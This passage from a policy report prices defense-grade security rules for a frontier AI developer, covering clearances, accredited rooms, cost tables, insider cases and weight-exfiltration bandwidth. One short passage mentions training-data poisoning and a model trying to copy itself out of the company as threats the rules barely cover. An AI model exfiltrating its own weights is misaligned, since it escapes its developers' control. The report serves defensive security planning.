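Schwartz wants the Pentagon to make more use of companies such as Nooks, a small business that leases SCIF space. A startup that rents pays thousands of dollars for a room instead of hundreds of thousands, but approval can be slow. Four companies told MITRE that permission to share a SCIF took 10 weeks on average, and seven reported an average of almost 17 weeks for special access program facilities. The longest wait for each type of facility was a year.

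Some requests fail. One company says it had an offer to share an accredited, shielded room in its own building, and that the customer who controlled the room was willing to put protections in writing. By its account, DCSA refused because of a dispute over who controlled the door, and the company had to build another SCIF in the same building. DCSA may have had reasons it didn't share.

One rental company also reportedly charged a bidder a nonrefundable fee to reserve space, though MITRE couldn't verify this. If such a fee were $10,000 and a startup won one bid in five, it would spend $50,000 on reservations for each contract it won. MITRE wants to require refunds for losing bidders. Rental companies would then bear the risk of empty rooms and probably charge higher rents, but a startup can afford rent more easily once it has a contract.

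Security help is easier to buy. The 21 service firms in MITRE's study represented 3,269 companies, so using one is already common. A startup can hire such a firm to do much of the work, but its facility security officer has to be an employee. MITRE didn't measure whether clients of these firms get cleared sooner.

Building on a cloud service that the government has already approved should spare a startup much of the engineering. But contractors told MITRE that even after DCSA and the Pentagon's network agency have authorized the cloud, they often need separate approval from the owner of the classified information, which can take months. They don't need that approval for an authorized classified system outside the cloud. Large companies have delayed moving to classified clouds because of this rule. MITRE wants the extra approval dropped unless a program has a specific risk. This would have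 little downside, since the government has already examined the service.

### What Congress has done

Congress has helped newcomers in some ways and added to their work in others. It has given DCSA significant funding for the new filing system, and MITRE cites the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 as a basis for expanding rented classified space. Schwartz told the House committee that its chairman's draft of the 2027 act called compliance "a significant barrier to entry".

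But the extra ownership reviews that Congress required in Section 847 could lengthen the startup's nine-month wait. That could cancel out much of the time that TurboFCL and the new filing system save.

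## What the same rules would cost a frontier AI developer

A startup accepts the defense security rules to win a contract, while a frontier AI developer might adopt them to keep foreign intelligence services from stealing its technology. No US law requires a developer without government work to follow these rules, and such a developer would have no defense contracts through which to recover the cost.

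### RAND's five security levels

Most proposals start from a 2024 report by the research organization RAND on securing model weights. It grades security in levels, according to the strongest attacker a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the top three borrow directly from federal security rules.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Federal rule that RAND includes |
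|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | None specific to defense |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders | NIST SP 800-171, and later CMMC Level 3 |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | FedRAMP High |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equivalent to Top Secret and SCI |

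The federal rules are only part of each list. Level 4 also calls for vetting investors, and Level 5 calls for a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone and eight independent layers of security. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve Level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. A developer that met every rule for classified work would still be well short of Level 5.

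RAND's 32 interviewees largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously slow down the most capable states.

### Who wants defense-grade security

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft and the most detailed plan for the top level. Its writers belong to a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from AI developers. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It applies the construction rules for SCIFs to AI offices and data centers. However, the company's chief security officer accredits the rooms, and private vetting replaces government clearances.

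The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to Level 5 within six months of deciding to. It therefore starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chip designs.

Companies might not do this unprompted, according to a proposal from the think tank IFP, because a developer bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and it loses ground to competitors if it alone pays for strong security. IFP wants the government to test small secure facilities, then own full-scale ones that companies help to run. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise argues that the government should treat developers' security as its own responsibility.

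In section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys, covering model weights, source code and training methods. The Pentagon must build the rules into its existing frameworks, including CMMC, and weigh their benefits against slower AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The law sets no deadline for the rules, and the Pentagon has since suspended most of CMMC's planned expansion.

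Other federal measures mostly concern what models can do rather than how companies protect them. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licensing. A House bill introduced in September would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release.

Developers have promised less security than these proposals would require. IFP's 2025 review of their published policies found that Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific measures for a comparable danger. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the Level 5 draft, but according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

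Frontier developers' actual security may be better than what they promise. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly Level 3, which would make them a hard target for criminals but not for states. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also found their security far too weak against priority attacks by hostile states.

### Recent incidents

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI had found the device in a San Francisco office around September 30, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Officials say the device was meant to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The engineer, a Saudi national who joined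 the company in 2025, has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two earlier cases. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In April 2026 unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor.

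None of the three involved a known theft of weights. Two reportedly targeted what employees say and write to each other, which a company can't protect just by securing its servers.

### Pricing three degrees of protection

The example below is a developer with 3,000 employees that spends $7 billion a year on computing, $5 billion of it on research and training. Those amounts are close to what the research group Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024. There are three cases:

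- **CUI rules for everyone.** The whole company follows NIST SP 800-171, as if its technology were CUI.
- **A cleared enclave.** Between 100 and 400 people with Top Secret clearances handle unreleased weights and training code in accredited rooms. Half of the research computing moves into accredited data centers. Everyone else follows the CUI rules.
- **The whole company under classified rules.** All 3,000 people need clearances and work in accredited space, and all research computing moves into accredited data centers.

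For the CUI rules, the low estimate assumes the developer already has most of the controls and spends another $1,000 per employee each year, plus $39,000 for outside certification. The high estimate uses the full $3,000 per employee from the earlier enclave example and adds the Pentagon's figures for CMMC Level 3, which are $21.1 million once and $4.12 million a year. It also includes $3.7 million to bring the company's computing up to FedRAMP standards, the most that any provider reported to GAO. The one-time amounts are spread over five years.

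The other two cases use these inputs:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited space per person | 100 square feet | 100 square feet |
| Construction, spread over ten years | $500 per square foot | $1,000 per square foot |
| Alarms and upkeep, per year | $7.50 per square foot | $7.50 per square foot |
| Guard posts at $394,000 a year | 1 for the enclave, 5 for the company | 4 for the enclave, 15 for the company |
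| Security officers at $198,000 a year | One per 90 cleared people | One per 38 cleared people |
| Vetting | The government pays | The company pays $6,240 each for a fifth of cleared staff every year, and $94.80 a year to monitor each person |
| Foreign ownership | One form and 150 hours of legal work, $114,000 | A special security agreement, $6.4 million a year |
| Extra cost of accredited computing | 2% | 25% |

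The $6.4 million is the earlier budget for a 300-person company, with network and shared-services costs multiplied by ten and the costs of the directors, compliance manager, lawyers and form unchanged.

The computing percentages also come from earlier examples. The 2 percent is the added cost of cleared staff in a large region, and the 25 percent is Amazon's markup on ordinary servers in its government region.

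| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | CUI rules for everyone | Cleared enclave | Whole company classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI protections | 3.0–18.1 | 3.0–18.1 | 3.0–18.1 |
| Accredited rooms | none | 0.6–4.3 | 17.3–32.3 |
| Guards and security officers | none | 0.8–3.8 | 8.7–21.6 |
| Vetting | none | 0–0.5 | 0–4.0 |
| Foreign ownership measures | none | 0.1–6.4 | 0.1–6.4 |
| **Total without computing** | **3–18** | **5–33** | **29–82** |
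| Extra cost of computing | none | 50–625 | 100–1,250 |
| **Total** | **3–18** | **55–658** | **129–1,332** |
| Share of $7 billion computing budget | 0.04–0.3% | 0.8–9% | 2–19% |

Rooms for the whole company would take up 300,000 square feet and cost $150 million to $300 million to build. That would be a huge expense for an ordinary defense contractor, but it is at most about what this developer spends on computing in two weeks.

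The extra cost of computing matters far more, and it is the least certain figure in the table. The low estimate of 2 percent leaves out shielding and special construction. The high estimate of 25 percent is a retail markup for an unclassified service, so it includes the provider's profit and may be a poor guide to what a developer would pay to secure its own data center. The price of Amazon's planned government data centers is within the commercial range, which suggests that the true premium could be near the low end.

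Meeting the Level 5 draft would cost more than any of these cases. It requires, for example, a shielded enclosure around every rack of machines that handles protected weights, inside a building that is already shielded. IFP expects full-scale Level 5 facilities to need tens of billions of dollars. Much of that would presumably buy chips, power and buildings that a developer needs anyway, so security would account for only part of the total.

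Other companies' budgets are much larger than the one in the example. Meta alone pledged $60 billion to $65 billion for AI in 2025, according to *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and some analysts expect the biggest cloud companies' combined capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027 (Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*). Rooms and guards become a smaller share of the budget as it grows, but the computing premium doesn't, because it rises with the amount of computing.

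### What the enclave can't cover

Customers reach a commercial model over the internet, so a developer can't serve them from an isolated network. The table therefore assumes that a model leaves the accredited data centers when the company releases it. From then on, a thief could try to steal the copy that serves customers. RAND says Level 5 security for models in public use needs more research.

The enclave would still protect models during the months before release, as well as models that the company never releases. Thiergart and colleagues expect these internal models to become more valuable as AI takes over more AI research. If they are right, isolation will cost developers less in lost sales than it would today.

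The law also makes it hard to put the whole company under classified rules. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It could normally classify a developer's privately funded weights only under a government contract or a new law. The company could adopt the rules voluntarily, but it would have to do so without government clearances.

### Waiting for clearances

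The totals leave out the months employees would spend waiting for clearances. A contractor's first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average. At the earlier estimate of $70,000 for each half-idle engineer, the wait would cost $28 million for 400 people and $210 million for all 3,000. If a fifth of the staff were new each year, clearing the whole company would cost another $42 million a year. AI researchers often earn far more than the $150,000 salary behind these figures, so the real cost could be several times higher.

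The enclave has a big advantage because people can keep doing their ordinary work while they wait for clearances. If the whole company were classified, new recruits could do almost no work during that time.

The delay could also matter to the government. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals for frontier AI security from the think tank IAPS, puts China's AI industry about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. The average wait for a clearance is eight months. No sensible developer would stop work until everyone had a clearance, but a plan that took even a third of its best researchers off their projects for that long might lose some of the lead it was meant to protect.

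### Researchers who couldn't be cleared

Normally, only US citizens can get a clearance, and AI developers depend heavily on people born elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, 37 percent in the United States and the rest in other countries.

A foreign degree doesn't make someone a foreign citizen, and many of these researchers have since become US citizens. If half of those with foreign degrees aren't US citizens, just under a third of top researchers couldn't be cleared. Developers don't publish the share for all 3,000 employees, but it is probably lower, since sales, legal and office staff are more likely to be citizens.

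Classifying the whole company would force these researchers out. Some might go to a foreign competitor and take what they know with them, which would work against the purpose of the rules. With an enclave, they could stay and work on other projects, although a developer might struggle to find enough interesting work that doesn't involve its best model.

Private vetting could include noncitizens, but it is weaker than a government investigation. Under the Level 5 draft, employees fill in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and the company interviews people who know those in the most sensitive jobs, but it can't search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies may need government help or new legal powers to vet people well enough. IFP points out that nuclear power companies already operate under special screening rules, which could be a model.

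### Slower research

Nobody has measured how much these rules would slow AI research. Under the Level 5 draft, researchers couldn't type code and run it on the spot inside the part of the network that holds the weights, because the company would have to test and sign every program first. Large transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several data centers.

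Protecting techniques and know-how might be even more disruptive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), concludes that stopping the most capable states from stealing them could require isolated buildings and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Researchers would also have to share results with fewer colleagues, and some teams would probably repeat each other's work.

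Small delays are expensive at this scale. If the rules wasted 5 percent of the $5 billion research computing budget, the developer would lose $250 million a year, about three times the highest estimate for everything in the table except computing. If a data center with half the research computing stood idle for a month awaiting accreditation, the developer would lose about $208 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that how quickly a data center starts running affects its financial return more than energy prices or taxes do.

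RAND's interviewees disagreed most about measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration. Some said that model weights can't be safe unless only a few dozen people have access. Others considered that limit unnecessary or impossible. As a compromise, RAND suggests letting many researchers use the weights through software that doesn't allow copying. That would probably slow research less than denying most of them access.

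### Foreign investors

Developers have raised a lot of money abroad. The Japanese company SoftBank owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and state investment funds from Qatar and Singapore joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. If these stakes are passive, DCSA might ask only for a board resolution, its mildest measure.

A developer could lose much more if it had to turn foreign investors away. Suppose it raises $10 billion and, without foreign bidders, has to accept a valuation 5 percent lower. Its existing owners would give up about $500 million more in shares. That is nearly 80 times the highest yearly estimate for ownership measures, although they would lose this only when the company raised money.

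### Too few accredited data centers

At $3 an hour, $5 billion would rent about 190,000 accelerators for a year. At two kilowatts each, they would need about 380 megawatts, or 29 percent of Amazon's planned expansion for government customers. Two or three developers of this size could use most of that expansion and leave little for the government.

Developers would therefore have to build their own accredited data centers. IFP says no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current AI chips also lack some of the protections that Level 5 requires, and chipmakers need years to design them in.

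### What thefts from contractors show

Cleared contractors have lost secrets despite the rules. These are four of the best-known cases:

| Loss | How it happened | Was the material under classified rules? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA files, 2013 | Edward Snowden, a cleared contractor employee, copied them and gave them to journalists | Yes |
| Intelligence files, up to 2016 | Harold Martin, a cleared contractor employee, took them home over about 20 years | Yes |
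| Navy submarine warfare data, 2018 | Chinese government hackers broke into a contractor, according to the Washington Post | No, it was on an unclassified network |
| Weapons information, 2020–2022 | Russian state-sponsored hackers targeted cleared contractors | No, the known losses were unclassified |

In these four cases, outside hackers took material from ordinary networks, while people the government had cleared took the classified material. That suggests that isolated networks stop many remote attacks and that vetting is less effective against insiders. Four cases can't prove this, partly because the government has good reason to hide a break-in to a classified network. Isolation can also fail, as it did in 2008, when malware on a flash drive got into the US military's classified systems.

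Vetting also creates a security risk. Lohn (2026), in testimony about Chinese hacking, mentions the theft of government personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. Those records included clearance questionnaires, and a developer that collected similar forms from its researchers would give spies another valuable target.

The rules might have made the alleged recording at OpenAI harder. They ban unauthorized electronic devices in a SCIF, and the accused engineer couldn't normally have held a clearance. But Snowden and Martin were both citizens who had passed background investigations, so a citizens-only rule would not have stopped them.

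### Compliance and security

A developer could satisfy the defense rules and still leave its models easy to steal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. An inspector could approve the locks, alarms and staff training records while a complete checkpoint sat on a poorly protected server. RAND warns that detailed rules can distract an organization from its own weaknesses, and that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another.

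The defense rules also barely address some dangers specific to AI, such as an attacker hiding instructions in training data or a model trying to copy itself out of the company. The Level 5 draft requires screening for malicious data but says that no current method works reliably against skilled attackers. It leaves specific defenses against misbehaving models to later versions.

Still, RAND doubts that anyone can defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with standard products and methods. If the weights are on a network with no outside connection, the attacker needs an insider, a compromised part or physical access, all of which are slower and riskier than hacking from abroad.

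Weights are also unusually easy to contain because they are so large. As IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out, nobody can memorize them or read them out over the phone. If a model takes up two terabytes and the company limits the enclave's outgoing connection to one megabit per second, stealing the whole file would take about 185 days, which gives the security team a good chance to notice. At 100 megabits per second, it would take less than two days.

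A slow connection wouldn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Martin had devices at home with about 50 terabytes of data, although not all of it was classified. A slow connection also wouldn't protect a training method that an employee can explain in a short conversation. An enclave would therefore protect weights much better than ideas, and most of the extra cost of classifying the whole company would go toward protecting ideas.

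Whether the enclave is worth buying depends on how much theft it prevents, which nobody knows. If losing a model would cost the developer $1 billion, the enclave would have to reduce the yearly chance of theft by about 5 percentage points to justify its cost at the low estimate, and by 66 points at the high one. If the theft would cost the whole country $10 billion, the required reduction falls to between 0.5 and 7 points. On those assumptions, a government could reasonably want an enclave that the company has no commercial reason to build. IAPS proposes a small pilot that would run AI models under advanced security to test whether the security works and what it costs. Data from even one such facility could replace the 2-to-25-percent guess for computing, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in the estimate.
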